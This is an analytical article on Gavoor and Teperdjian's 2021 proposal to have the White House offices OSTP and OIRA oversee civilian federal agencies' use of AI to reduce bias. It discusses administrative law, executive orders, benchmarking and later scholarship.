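# Gavoor and Teperdjian's proposal for reducing AI bias in US federal agencies

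## AI in federal agencies and its oversight before 2021

US federal agencies award disability benefits, grant patents, screen air travellers and police the stock market. By 2020 many of them were trying out artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of that work, but they had no shared list of their systems and few shared checks on how those systems treated people. In the law review essay *A Structural Solution to Mitigating Artificial Intelligence Bias in Administrative Agencies*, the lawyers Aram Gavoor and Raffi Teperdjian (2021) asked the President to put two White House offices in charge of how civilian agencies adopt and use AI. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would make the policy, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) would coordinate quality control. Gavoor and Teperdjian were mainly worried about AI bias, which here means systematic error in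 an AI system's results that disadvantages a group and arises from the system's training data or design. They left out military and intelligence uses because those have their own principles.

### Rules, cases and courts

Agencies act on the public mostly through rulemaking and adjudication. In rulemaking, an agency makes a general rule, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments (notice and comment). In adjudication, it decides an individual case, such as one person's claim for disability benefits, after some form of hearing. The hearing can range from little more than advance notice and a brief chance to respond to something close to a full trial. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs both activities and how courts review them.

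AI fits imperfectly into this scheme. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that studies administrative procedure and recommends improvements, described possible lawsuits in *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Someone who loses a case that an agency decided with AI could argue that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", and the court would ask whether the agency had weighed the relevant evidence and explained its reasoning. If a system narrows what agency staff may decide, or determines people's legal rights, a plaintiff could argue that it is a rule and that the agency unlawfully skipped notice and comment. A plaintiff could also claim a violation of the constitutional right to due process, and the court would then weigh the individual's interest against the government's and consider how much more procedure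 would help.

Courts review agencies' enforcement decisions least of all. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges normally may not review an agency's decision whether to pursue a suspected violator, unless Congress has set guidelines for that choice. Choosing targets for investigation is one of the more common uses of AI in government, so much of the government's AI use is beyond judicial review.

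Even where a suit is possible, it starts from one person's case, while a faulty AI system repeats its error in every case. In *Government by Algorithm*, Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) doubted that individual challenges would reveal such errors. They drew on the legal scholar Danielle Citron's argument that an expensive examination of a system could be worth its cost over thousands or millions of decisions, but that a court balancing the interests in a single case does not count that wider benefit.

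### What OMB, OIRA and OSTP could do

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, oversees agencies' budgets and management, partly by issuing circulars and memoranda. Within OMB, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), created in 1980, reviews agencies' significant draft rules. Congress created a separate office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), in 1976 to advise the President on science and technology. OSTP also coordinates science policy between agencies and helps OMB review research budgets each year. These functions gave OSTP influence, but no power to stop an agency from using a particular system.

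OIRA could hold up significant regulations under Executive Order 12,866, which President Bill Clinton issued in 1993 and which was still in force in 2021. An agency sends OIRA a list of its planned regulations and marks those it considers significant. OIRA then has ten working days to add others. A rule is significant if, for example, it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, alters people's rights under benefit programs, or raises novel legal or policy issues. The agency submits the draft text of each significant rule, an explanation of why it is needed, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. OIRA normally has 90 days to clear the draft or return it with written reasons, and the agency may not publish the rule in the meantime unless the law requires it. If the agency and OMB cannot agree, the President, or the Vice President at the President's request, settles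 the matter. Afterwards, OIRA releases the documents it exchanged with the agency. According to Gavoor and Teperdjian, OIRA staff had reviewed 500 to 700 significant rules a year since 1994.

Under Order 12,866, OIRA may review only significant regulatory actions, meaning steps that lead or should lead to a rule. If the Social Security Administration bought software that flags doubtful disability claims and had its staff use it without drafting a regulation, OIRA would have nothing to review. ACUS suggested that such software might itself count as a rule, but a court would probably have to decide that, and only after someone sued. The order also exempts rules about an agency's own organization, management or personnel, which would cover many internal AI tools.

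Independent regulatory agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were not subject to the review, although the Justice Department concluded in 2019 that the President could legally extend it to them. OIRA also did some work that did not depend on draft rules. It developed federal privacy policy and oversaw how agencies carried it out, a precedent that Gavoor and Teperdjian cite in OIRA's favor.

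### How a trained model acquires bias

Most of the AI at issue in 2020 was machine learning, in which a program uses correlations it finds in a large set of past examples, rather than hand-written rules, to make predictions about new cases. If the past examples reflect a preference for one group, the program is likely to learn that preference.

Amazon's recruiting tool is the standard example of AI bias. Dastin (2018) described it in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on the accounts of five people familiar with the project. From 2014, an Amazon team built programs to score job applicants from one to five stars. It eventually made 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught each to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The team trained the models on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them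 from men. By 2015, the company saw that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges.

Amazon's engineers edited the programs to treat those terms as neutral, but a résumé reveals its author's sex in many other ways. The models favored verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", and no one could be sure that they would not use other substitutes for gender. Gavoor and Teperdjian write that Amazon gave up because the unfair inferences continued after the explicit mentions of gender were gone. Dastin's account of the project's end adds that the models also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, with results close to random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate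 candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

In government data too, hiding race and sex from a model achieves little as the number of variables grows, Engstrom and colleagues explain, because the program can infer them from the other variables with very high probability. They also describe other sources of bias. A face recognition system trained mostly on light-skinned faces will make more mistakes with dark-skinned ones. Records from welfare programs cover the poor far more fully than the wealthy, who pay privately for drug treatment or counselling, so a model that relies on these records may rate the poor as riskier. The ACUS statement adds that a biased system's errors can enter the data it later learns from.

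Correcting for bias also requires choosing which measure to equalize across groups, and some measures cannot be equalized at the same time. Suppose a fraud detector catches 80% of the fraudulent claims in each of two groups, and 80% of the claims it flags in each group are fraudulent. In the first group, 500 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent. The detector catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 honest claims, or 20%. In the second group, 200 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, so it catches 160 and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 honest claims, or 5%. An honest claimant in the first group is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged, although the detector is equally accurate by the other two measures. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection also restricts taking race or sex into account to correct a model, which researchers often recommend.

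### What the 2020 ACUS study found

*Government by Algorithm*, published in February 2020, was the first systematic attempt to find out what AI agencies were using. ACUS commissioned it from a team at Stanford and New York University. The team started with a list of roughly 300 federal bodies and removed those with fewer than 400 employees, then the military and intelligence organizations, which left 142. From January to August 2019, the team searched the web for signs of machine learning in each agency's core work. It had tried surveying officials but found the searches more reliable, though they could only find uses that were public.

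Engstrom and colleagues found that 64 of the 142 agencies, or 45%, were using, testing or planning an AI system, so the usual summary that nearly half of agencies had used AI is too strong. The team counted 157 uses, of which 53 were fully in operation. Ten agencies accounted for 77 of the 157, with the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs (12) and the SEC (10) at the top. Agency staff had built a little over half of the systems.

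The team's computer scientists also graded each use for technical sophistication and put 12% of uses in the highest class. Gavoor and Teperdjian report this as 12% of agencies. The figure is also weak because, for 61% of uses, there was too little public documentation to determine the agency's method. Among the uses that the team could grade, 31% were in the highest class.

None of the agencies the team examined had a systematic procedure for checking whether an AI tool was biased.

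### Three options for reform

Engstrom and colleagues set out three ways to hold agencies accountable for their AI. The most modest relies on the APA, either as it stands or with amendments. Congress could require notice and comment for certain AI tools, such as those that staff must use and may not override. It could also require notice and comment on the score at which a tool labels someone "high risk", since moving that cut-off trades missed violators against false alarms, and the public might reasonably want a say in that choice. Courts or Congress could also relax the rule in *Heckler v. Chaney*. Engstrom and colleagues cautioned that judges may not understand what an agency shows them, and that models change. One SEC model learns from a growing stock of past referrals to the enforcement staff, so the agency might end up using a different model from the one the public commented on.

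A more ambitious option is an AI oversight board, either one inside each agency or a single new agency with authority to look into all the others. Technologists, lawyers and agency representatives on the board would monitor and investigate agencies' AI and recommend changes. Gavoor and Teperdjian later called such a board unnecessary.

The remaining option is benchmarking, in which an agency keeps deciding a random share of its cases without the AI system and compares the results with the rest. For example, the Social Security Administration could switch off Insight, its program that searches draft disability decisions for errors, in some randomly chosen cases. Because the cases are split at random, a large difference in outcomes suggests that the software, or staff who defer to it too readily, caused it. Human decisions are an imperfect standard for comparison, since they are often the source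 of the bias. A difference shows that the tool changes results, but someone still has to work out which results are fairer.

### The executive orders of 2019 and 2020

President Donald Trump issued two orders on AI before the essay appeared. The first, *Executive Order 13859* (2019), was mostly about American leadership in AI. It made AI a priority in agencies' research budgets, opened more federal data to researchers, and called for technical standards and training. Trump also told OMB to work with OSTP and others on a memorandum about how agencies should regulate AI in the industries they oversee. The memorandum was due within 180 days, but OMB issued the final version in November 2020, about fifteen months late. The order did not require agencies to list the AI they used themselves.

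That requirement came with Executive Order 13,960 of December 3, 2020, which the Federal Register (2020) published five days later. It laid down nine principles for civilian agencies. Their AI had to be:

- lawful and respectful of the nation's values
- purposeful and performance-driven
- accurate, reliable and effective
- safe, secure and resilient
- understandable
- responsible and traceable
- regularly monitored
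- transparent
- accountable

Gavoor and Teperdjian attribute these nine principles to the 2019 order, but that order has five different principles, on other subjects. The word "bias" does not appear in the nine, though the first comes closest by requiring respect for civil rights laws.

The order's main practical requirement was the AI use case inventory, a list of the AI systems an agency uses or plans to use. A council of the agencies' chief information officers had 60 days to set the format. Agencies then had 180 days to produce their first inventories, which put the deadline at the end of July 2021. They had to prepare new inventories every year and publish them as far as practicable. Within 120 days of finishing an inventory, an agency also had to plan how to fix or retire any system that did not comply. But an official from the same agency approved the plan, and the agency only had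 to "strive" to carry it out with existing funds.

Trump's order exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, AI in national security systems, research projects, and AI inside ordinary commercial products such as word processors. The lists of AI uses excluded classified and sensitive ones. The order gave no one a right to sue over a breach. It gave OMB 180 days to publish a roadmap for further guidance and assigned no tasks to OIRA or OSTP.

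## The 2021 proposal to put OSTP and OIRA in charge

When the essay appeared in July 2021, Gavoor was a professorial lecturer at the George Washington University Law School. Teperdjian was an attorney at the law firm Ropes & Gray and had an undergraduate degree in computer information systems and finance. Their intended audience was the new Biden administration. Trump's orders had given agencies principles and told them to list their AI systems, but Gavoor and Teperdjian thought the government still lacked an institution that could make agencies comply.

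### The case for central control

Gavoor and Teperdjian start from five observations:

- the public broadly supports careful management of AI
- agencies already use many AI systems, and no one has a full account of them
- the public knows too little about when and how agencies use these systems
- some uses raise privacy concerns
- AI systems are prone to bias

As evidence of public support, Gavoor and Teperdjian cite a 2019 survey in which 82% of Americans wanted robots or AI to be carefully managed. The question was about AI in general, so it is weak evidence for any particular way of supervising agencies. Their other observations describe a real problem, but a new statute or stricter rules inside each agency might address it just as well.

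Gavoor and Teperdjian argue for White House oversight because an agency that has spent money on an AI system may be so keen to finish it that it plays down or ignores warning signs. They expect central review, benchmarking and comments from other agencies to catch what the agency overlooks. They present this sunk-cost problem as a possibility and name no agency where it happened, though they note that there was no data on whether agencies had ever retired an AI system. Amazon abandoned its biased recruiting tool despite the work it had put in, so sunk costs do not always keep an organization from dropping a flawed system.

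They also argue that a system can go wrong after passing its first checks, because the law changes. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the federal ban on job discrimination "because of sex" also protects gay and transgender workers. An agency would have to adjust any AI system that makes decisions about these workers. Suppose an agency had trained a program to rank discrimination complaints by how similar ones had fared. If complaints from gay workers had usually failed, the program would keep ranking new ones low until someone retrained it. Retraining on new data could then introduce new biases.

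The data can change too. The SEC's fraud-prediction model, for example, keeps learning from new referrals. Engstrom and colleagues add that different people contribute to each referral, and that a bad prediction may disappear when the model is updated. So a single check before launch is not enough. But the SEC's own engineers might be better placed than the White House to keep checking. Engstrom and colleagues favored in-house expertise for enforcement tools because violators keep changing their methods, and the people who update a model need to know what investigators are finding.

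### Why not Congress or an oversight board?

Gavoor and Teperdjian thought legislation would be valuable, but they did not want to wait for it. They complained of "congressional torpor" on technology and cited a prediction that the closely divided Senate was unlikely to create a new regulator.

In a defense act that became law in January 2021, Congress set up a national AI initiative and created a National Cyber Director in the White House to coordinate agencies' cybersecurity work. Gavoor and Teperdjian took the new post as an encouraging sign that Congress might also accept more central control of AI. The precedent is awkward for them because Congress created a new office by statute, while they wanted the President to use existing offices. An executive order is faster than a statute, but the next president can revoke it. They said that OIRA and OSTP should have a central role even if Biden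 revoked Trump's AI orders, but did not discuss how their own proposed order would survive a change of president.

Gavoor and Teperdjian called an independent AI oversight board "unnecessary and superfluous" if OIRA and OSTP had the proposed authority, because Congress and inspectors general already oversee agencies. Some evidence for this comes from the Social Security Administration, whose inspector general audited Insight, the agency's error-checking program. Engstrom and colleagues report that 20% of the adjudicators surveyed said the flagged errors were inaccurate, and 35% said there was no way to submit feedback. So an inspector general can find faults in an AI tool, at least once it is in use. Relying on Congress fits less well with the complaint about torpor, although holding a hearing is much easier than passing a law.

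A board would do much the same work as OIRA and OSTP. The main difference is that it would be more independent, because the two White House offices work for a president who may want agencies to adopt AI quickly.

### Benchmarking with a random sample

Gavoor and Teperdjian called benchmarking essential. It would help the public, lawmakers and perhaps courts understand decisions made with AI, and keep staff in practice at deciding cases themselves. An agency with enough staff could also have them review some of the AI system's decisions.

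The SEC had done less than this by 2020. According to Engstrom and colleagues, it had tested one tool against proven cases of insider trading and found that the tool could predict all or nearly all of them. In one regional office, it had also checked how often examiners confirmed the problems its fraud-prediction model flagged. But it had not set aside a random sample of targets for staff to investigate without AI.

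In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, 2,000 of them from members of one group. Staff decide a random 10% of the claims alone and the rest with help from an AI system. The staff-only sample includes 200 of the group's claims, and staff grant 120 of them, or 60%. Staff using the AI system grant 936 of the group's other 1,800 claims, or 52%.

Some of this gap could be luck, since a different random sample would have contained different claims. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences:

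√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 1,800) ≈ 0.037

The gap of 8 percentage points is about 2.2 standard errors. If the AI system made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur only about 3% of the time, so the system probably lowers the group's grant rate. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the data are consistent with anything from about 1 to 15 points. For a group with only 200 claims, about 20 would be in the staff-only sample, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

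The agency would also need to check the grant rate for the other 8,000 claims. If that rate also fell by 8 points, the system would be stricter with everyone. If it stayed the same, the system would be changing results for this group in particular.

Even then, the agency would not know which results were right. If a careful review of the files showed that 70% of the group's claims deserved approval, staff alone would be too harsh and the AI system would make the error worse. If the right figure were 52%, the system might have corrected decisions that were too generous. The comparison could also miss bias completely. If the system learned from the past decisions of biased staff, both might grant 52% of the group's claims when 70% deserved approval, and there would be no gap to see. Benchmarking therefore works best alongside an independent check of some decisions against the evidence in the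 file.

### How the two offices would share the work

Under the proposal, OSTP would develop policy on how civilian agencies adopt and use AI. It would work out which technical and anti-bias standards should exist, advise OIRA on how much oversight is appropriate, and bring together experts from inside and outside government.

OIRA would coordinate quality control. It would assess the risks of individual AI systems using the approach of Executive Order 12,866, the 1993 order on regulatory review. It would also disclose which changes agencies made on its recommendation, as it already does for draft rules. OSTP and OIRA would together issue mandatory requirements and advice on good practice, and provide or commission impartial experts. They could also request further studies from ACUS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards.

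OIRA did not have the staff for this, so Gavoor and Teperdjian wanted it to hire data scientists, computer scientists and engineers. They also wanted OMB's lawyers to recruit specialists who could connect the technical details with the law. They expected the new staff to strengthen the government's cybersecurity too. They gave no headcount or budget. They quoted Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, who was "skeptical" that OMB had the resources even to document every AI system in the government.

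The essay is also unclear about how the two offices would divide the work. Its introduction assigns policymaking to OSTP and quality control to OIRA, but a later passage gives both offices policymaking authority. If they disagreed about a standard, the President would presumably have to decide, as with disputes under Order 12,866.

Another difficulty is that OSTP's work on Trump's American AI Initiative, which Gavoor and Teperdjian saw as a qualification for the job, involved promoting AI. OSTP's 2020 progress report included a commitment to double federal spending on nondefense AI research. An office that promotes AI may be reluctant to stop agencies from using it, just as an agency may be reluctant to stop using a system it has already paid for. OIRA might provide some balance, which is a reason for involving both offices, though Gavoor and Teperdjian do not make this argument.

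### The 2019 opinion on independent agencies

Gavoor and Teperdjian wrote that an executive order or presidential memorandum would be enough to put their plan into effect. This claim is harder to defend for independent agencies such as the SEC than for ordinary departments, because Congress has often limited the President's power to fire the leaders of independent agencies.

In two footnotes, Gavoor and Teperdjian cite a legal opinion on this problem, *Extending Regulatory Review Under Executive Order 12866 to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2019). The opinion is by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The office did not post it publicly until December 30, 2020, nearly 15 months after its date, according to the Federalist Society's *A President Presides Over the Entire Executive Branch*.

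The Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so the President must be able to supervise everyone who carries out federal law. Even when the President may fire an official only for reasons such as neglect of duty, the President must be able to check the official's work to judge whether such a reason exists. The office also considered other features of independent agencies, such as bipartisan boards and the right to bring their own lawsuits, and found no conflict with OIRA review. But it did not examine each agency's statute, and in 2009 it had warned that extending the review might be "legally controversial".

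The opinion relies heavily on the mildness of the review. OIRA can return a draft rule for reconsideration but cannot veto it, and the agency keeps the final decision. From July 2001 to October 2019, OIRA appears to have returned only 28 of the thousands of drafts it reviewed. Mandatory requirements for AI could leave an agency with less choice, which would weaken the opinion's support for them. Gavoor and Teperdjian's best legal argument probably comes from a broader passage that the office quoted from its own 1957 advice. Under that advice, the President may require independent commissions to obey executive orders of general application unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise.

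Extending Order 12,866 would still not bring the SEC's fraud-prediction model under review. The Office of Legal Counsel noted that the order does not cover decisions to take a violator to court, and the SEC uses its model even earlier, to decide whom to examine.

### A memorandum about private companies' AI

Gavoor and Teperdjian cite OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), known as M-21-06, as a precedent for their approach. They write that it already advised agencies "implementing AI" to follow the risk-based approach of Order 12,866. But on the first page, OMB limited the memorandum to AI "developed and deployed outside of the Federal government" and excluded agencies' own use of AI. The passage on risk that Gavoor and Teperdjian quote is about how agencies should regulate other people's AI. OIRA's only role in the memorandum is to coordinate regulation,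 which includes reviewing draft rules about AI.

The essay calls the memorandum "draft guidance" in a footnote, but the draft that OMB released under the same title in January 2020 contains the same exclusion, so the mistake does not come from a difference between versions. OMB later issued a memorandum on agencies' own AI, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

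The error means the proposal loses a precedent, but the President could still apply the same approach to agencies' own systems through a new order. OMB's instruction to compare an AI application with whatever it replaces, including whether it reduces discrimination, would transfer well because benchmarking makes that comparison. Weighing total costs against total benefits is riskier when the government decides people's claims. A tool that saved money and reduced errors overall might pass even if it treated one group worse, which equal protection law could forbid. OMB did include fairness and effects on different groups among the factors to consider, so a new order could give them more weight.

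### What the essay leaves open

As is normal for a proposal of this kind, the essay leaves many details for later, but some of them determine whether the plan would reduce bias at all. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes OMB memoranda as a layer between the principles in executive orders and agencies' daily practice. Gavoor and Teperdjian could reasonably answer that OSTP and OIRA would fill in the details in the same way.

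Gavoor and Teperdjian describe bias in general terms and do not say how to measure it. Some measures cannot be equalized at the same time, so OIRA could not pass or fail a system until someone had chosen one. Their proposal would leave anti-bias standards to OSTP. This is sensible in one respect, because Engstrom and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure fairness and thought the right choice might differ greatly from one field to another. But the choice also determines who is harmed by errors, and the proposal does not give the public a say in it.

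The essay also does not specify which systems OIRA would review, or when. The natural solution, which the essay does not spell out, is to copy Order 12,866, with agencies submitting their AI use case inventories and OIRA picking out the significant systems. But OIRA would have to step in earlier than it does for rules. Gavoor and Teperdjian cite work by David Lehr and Paul Ohm that divides machine learning into eight stages, from defining the problem and collecting data to deployment, and they complain that scholars neglect the early ones. If OIRA waited for a finished system, most of those stages would be over and the agency would already have spent its money. By Gavoor and Teperdjian's reasoning about sunk costs, the first review should come before the agency collects data or signs a contract. *Bostock* and the SEC model suggest further reviews whenever the law or the data changes substantially.

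The essay names no sanction for an agency that ignores OIRA. Order 12,866 works by holding up publication, but an agency can start using software without publishing anything. A new order could forbid agencies to use certain systems before OIRA clears them, and OMB could take violations into account when it prepares the budget. Neither idea is in the essay, but both rely on powers the White House already has.

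People harmed by a biased system would get no new remedy. They could still appeal within the agency or sue, and published benchmarking results might give them evidence of a pattern that they could not see from their own case. Gavoor and Teperdjian hint at this when they say that benchmarking could inform courts, but it is uncertain whether a court would hear a claim based on such evidence. Engstrom and colleagues discuss disparate impact claims, which allege that a practice burdens one group more than others. A federal appeals court had refused to hear such claims under the APA because it assumed that people could sue under civil rights law instead. The Supreme Court later held that individuals had no right to sue under the provision in question, and as of 2020 no court had decided whether that ruling meant these claims could be brought under the APA after all.

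The proposal has no separate rules for rulemaking and adjudication. A faulty program that sorts public comments may distort a policy, while one that helps decide disability claims may deprive someone of income. OIRA would need a new order to review a tool for deciding claims, because the tool is not a draft regulation. Gavoor and Teperdjian do ask for a new order, and they could point out that OIRA has long reviewed guidance documents as well as regulations. The order would also have to keep White House review separate from individual cases, because staff who can change a tool while claims are pending could influence who wins. The essay does not mention this safeguard.

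## How scholars and Gavoor's later work bear on the proposal

No published reply to the 2021 essay, official document about it or work citing it has been found, though a full search of legal databases might find some. Other scholars have also asked how to keep agencies' AI in check. In *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Haim looked to governance inside the agencies. In *The Automated State* (2024), David Freeman Engstrom, lead author of the 2020 ACUS study, wanted to adapt ordinary administrative law. Both works cite that study, but neither mentions Gavoor and Teperdjian in its opening pages, so the two works are relevant to the proposal but are not replies to it. Gavoor published two more works on AI, in 2022 and 2024.

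### How judges could end up setting the rules

Gavoor (2022), in *The Impending Judicial Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in the Administrative State*, warned that the President and Congress had limited time to set procedures to make agencies' AI more open and accountable. If they did not, judges might do so by sending decisions back to agencies for a fuller administrative record (the set of documents an agency had before it when it made a decision).

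The precedent is *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). Congress had barred federal money for highways through public parks if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, approved a highway through a park in Memphis without explaining why no alternative met that test. When opponents sued, the government relied on affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court called these after-the-fact reasons inadequate and told the lower court to review the full record that Volpe had when he made the decision. If the record did not explain his decision, the lower court could question the officials. The APA prescribed almost no procedure for such decisions, which required no trial-like hearing, so the ruling in effect created a duty to keep a usable record.

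Alter (2020) describes the rule that came out of the case, which limits a court to the record that existed when the official made the decision. Walker (2014), in *The Ordinary Remand Rule*, compares the judge to an appeals court, which takes no evidence itself. In later cases, sending an unexplained decision back to the agency (a remand) became the usual remedy.

Suppose an agency uses an AI model to rank towns' applications for flood-protection grants and rejects one town because of its low score. The rules could then develop as follows:

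1. The town sues, arguing that the rejection was arbitrary and capricious.
2. The agency gives the court its record, which consists of the application, the score and a short staff memo citing the score.
3. The judge cannot tell what the model weighed, and cannot hold a trial to find out.
4. The judge sends the decision back. The agency must explain how the model reached the score and how far staff relied on it, or decide again without the model.
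5. To avoid losing more cases, this agency and others start saving model versions, test results and staff notes for every decision.

Agencies would then be following a documentation rule that neither Congress nor the President had written.

In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), however, the Supreme Court held that judges may ask an agency for a better explanation but may not impose procedures that have no basis in law. A judge could probably make the agency explain the town's score, but an order to benchmark the model every year would be much harder to justify.

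Engstrom gives another reason to doubt that judges will take over. Courts defer to agencies' technical predictions, and most ask only that a model be "within the range of scientific defensibility" or bear a reasonable relationship to the data. They usually do not require agencies to release code or data. Remands also do little about AI that selects enforcement targets, because under *Heckler v. Chaney* courts cannot review most of those choices.

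Gavoor had already criticized part of *Overton Park*. When an agency has made formal findings, the decision lets a court look beyond the record only on a strong showing of bad faith. Gavoor and Platt (2020), in *Administrative Records After Dep't of Commerce v. N.Y*, recount that three Supreme Court justices had favorably noted their argument that the APA does not support this exception and that the parties in *Overton Park* had not briefed it. But the exception may be a plaintiff's best chance of discovering an AI tool that the agency left out of its record.

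The 2022 essay suggests that the White House could lose control of AI policy to the courts if it waits, which makes the 2021 plan more urgent. A standard from OSTP and OIRA on what agencies must save about each AI-assisted decision would help, because a judge with a complete record has less reason to send the case back. But White House review could make the record harder to interpret, because agencies usually leave internal deliberations out of it. A court might never learn that OIRA had asked for a change to the model. The 2021 proposal would partly solve this by having OIRA disclose the changes agencies make on its recommendation.

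### A testing method from banking

*A New Approach to Measuring AI Bias in Human Resources Functions* (Sonderling and Gavoor, 2024) proposed that the human resources industry adopt model risk management, a system of checks that banks use, to look for bias in AI used for hiring and other personnel decisions. Keith Sonderling was a member of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination. He and Gavoor expected the system to reduce discrimination charges and give firms a more stable regulatory environment.

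Federal bank regulators set out the approach in guidance in 2011. A bank lists its models and documents what each one assumes and where it may fail. People who did not build the model test it before use and again at intervals, partly by comparing its predictions with what happened. They need enough authority within the bank to get a faulty model changed. Government examiners then check that the bank is doing all this.

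Suppose a hiring tool passes 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, so the women's rate is 70% of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treated a figure below 80% as evidence that a selection method disadvantaged a group. The testers would look for the cause, and the firm would have to fix the tool or justify it.

The method would fill some of the gaps in the 2021 plan if agencies used it for their own AI. Independent testers have less reason than a project's managers to ignore warning signs, and repeated tests can catch a model that changes as it learns. OIRA could act as the examiner, which would take fewer staff than testing every system itself. But agencies that decide benefit claims have no agreed equivalent of the 80% rule. Sonderling and Gavoor describe model risk management as a proven success in finance since the 2008 crisis, but banks use it largely to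 avoid losing money on bad models, so its record there is limited evidence that it would find discrimination.

### Control from inside the agency

Haim argues that legislatures and courts lack the capacity and insight to hold agencies to account for their AI. A system's results depend heavily on how an agency's staff work with it. If an unemployment agency gives its reviewers AI recommendations, for example, the results will depend on whether the reviewers trust them, which a review of the software alone would miss. Haim also points to disability insurance, where repeated reforms and lawsuits failed to improve the system. Agencies' internal measures have sometimes done better at making decisions accurate and consistent.

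Haim therefore relies on internal administrative law, meaning the rules, guidelines and procedures the bureaucracy uses to govern itself, and finds a version of it for AI emerging in informal federal guidance. This version emphasizes continuous testing and in-house expertise, and calls for agencies to plan how staff will use a system's output, since keeping a human in the process does not ensure that they will catch mistakes.

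This is a problem for OIRA, whose staff mostly review documents and would not see how claims officers use a tool from day to day. Haim faults most accountability schemes for assessing a system at a single moment, and OIRA would do the same if it reviewed each tool once, as it does a draft rule. Haim also warns that statutes and court rulings can crowd out internal rules. A long OIRA checklist might have the same effect if agency staff did only what was on it.

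Gavoor and Teperdjian's argument about sunk costs is a good reply. Haim counts misaligned incentives among the obstacles to internal governance and allows for some oversight between agencies. The White House is also partly an insider, because OSTP published the 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, one of the guidance documents Haim draws on. The two positions are compatible if agencies do the daily testing and OIRA can inspect the results.

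### Which systems would count as AI?

Any central reviewer has to decide what to review. Engstrom recalls that a New York City task force on automated decisions spent weeks on whether its remit covered Excel spreadsheets. A broad definition covers nearly everything a modern government does, while a narrow one misses many of the systems that have done the most harm, because they were simple. Michigan wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud through its MiDAS program, which was a crude tool, and many such failures involved if-then rules that someone could print out and read.

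The 2021 essay has this problem. Its abstract raises concerns about bias in everything from "simple algorithms" to complex machine learning, but Gavoor and Teperdjian borrow their definition of AI from a defense act. That definition covers systems that learn from data or handle "varying and unpredictable circumstances" without much human oversight, so it might exclude a fixed set of if-then rules. OIRA could avoid the difficulty by choosing systems based on what they decide about people, regardless of the technology. This would suit the risk-based approach of the 2021 plan but add many older programs to OIRA's workload.

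Engstrom also doubts that more scrutiny is always good. Some Social Security judges grant 10% of disability claims and others 90%, so an imperfect AI tool might still make the system fairer. If OIRA took months to review that tool, claimants' outcomes would still depend on which judge they got during that time. Engstrom adds that well-funded groups exploit accountability procedures more readily than poor ones. Gavoor and Teperdjian accept that overregulation is a danger, and a risk-based review could let minor tools through quickly. It would help less with disability tools, which are high-risk and potentially very useful.

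For most systems, Engstrom expects accountability to come from lawsuits under existing law, because new legislation is unlikely. One precedent is *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), in which the Supreme Court let the Social Security Administration decide disability claims with a grid that matched facts about a claimant to a result. The agency had put the grid through notice and comment, and claimants could still present their own evidence before the agency applied it. Notice and comment would give the public a say, which the 2021 plan does not, though comments on a complex model would be less informed than comments on a grid that anyone could read.

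Executive orders are another route, and presidents have issued several on agencies' AI since 2021. White House control would be most useful in enforcement, where courts intervene least. ACUS (2024) reported that more agencies were using AI in regulatory enforcement, and discussed structural oversight separately. White House involvement is also most dangerous in enforcement, because officials who can adjust a model could influence whom the government investigates. Publishing every change to the model would expose such interference, but it could also show violators how to avoid detection.

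### Reviewing decisions made with language models

Many of the newer proposals for court review are about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A contributor to a symposium on AI and the APA at Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes that the APA requires officials to write out their reasons, which takes time. Language models, the contributor adds, quickly produce plausible prose even on technical subjects. This weakens the remedy in *Overton Park*, because an agency told to explain a decision could have a chatbot write the explanation, and the court would learn little about why the official made it.

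The Center for Progressive Reform, a policy research group, raises a related problem. An agency may not base a decision on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, but it might have no way of knowing whether its model used them. A longer record would not help if nobody can tell which factors affected the model's output.

Some lawyers want courts to adjust how they review agency decisions when agencies use AI. Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, would have judges scrutinize a decision more closely the more value-laden choices the agency left to AI. Leis had earlier set out to develop a standard for reviewing facts found by an AI system in formal adjudication, which involves a trial-like hearing. Both approaches rely on judges to catch the problem after the agency has acted, while Gavoor and Teperdjian want the White House to catch it sooner.

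Which approach works better depends on the error. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) describes an Arkansas program that reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". A judge could see that mistake in a single file, but a slight bias against one group would show only when someone compared many cases. OSTP could also decide in advance which errors matter most, leaving fewer value judgments to the AI.

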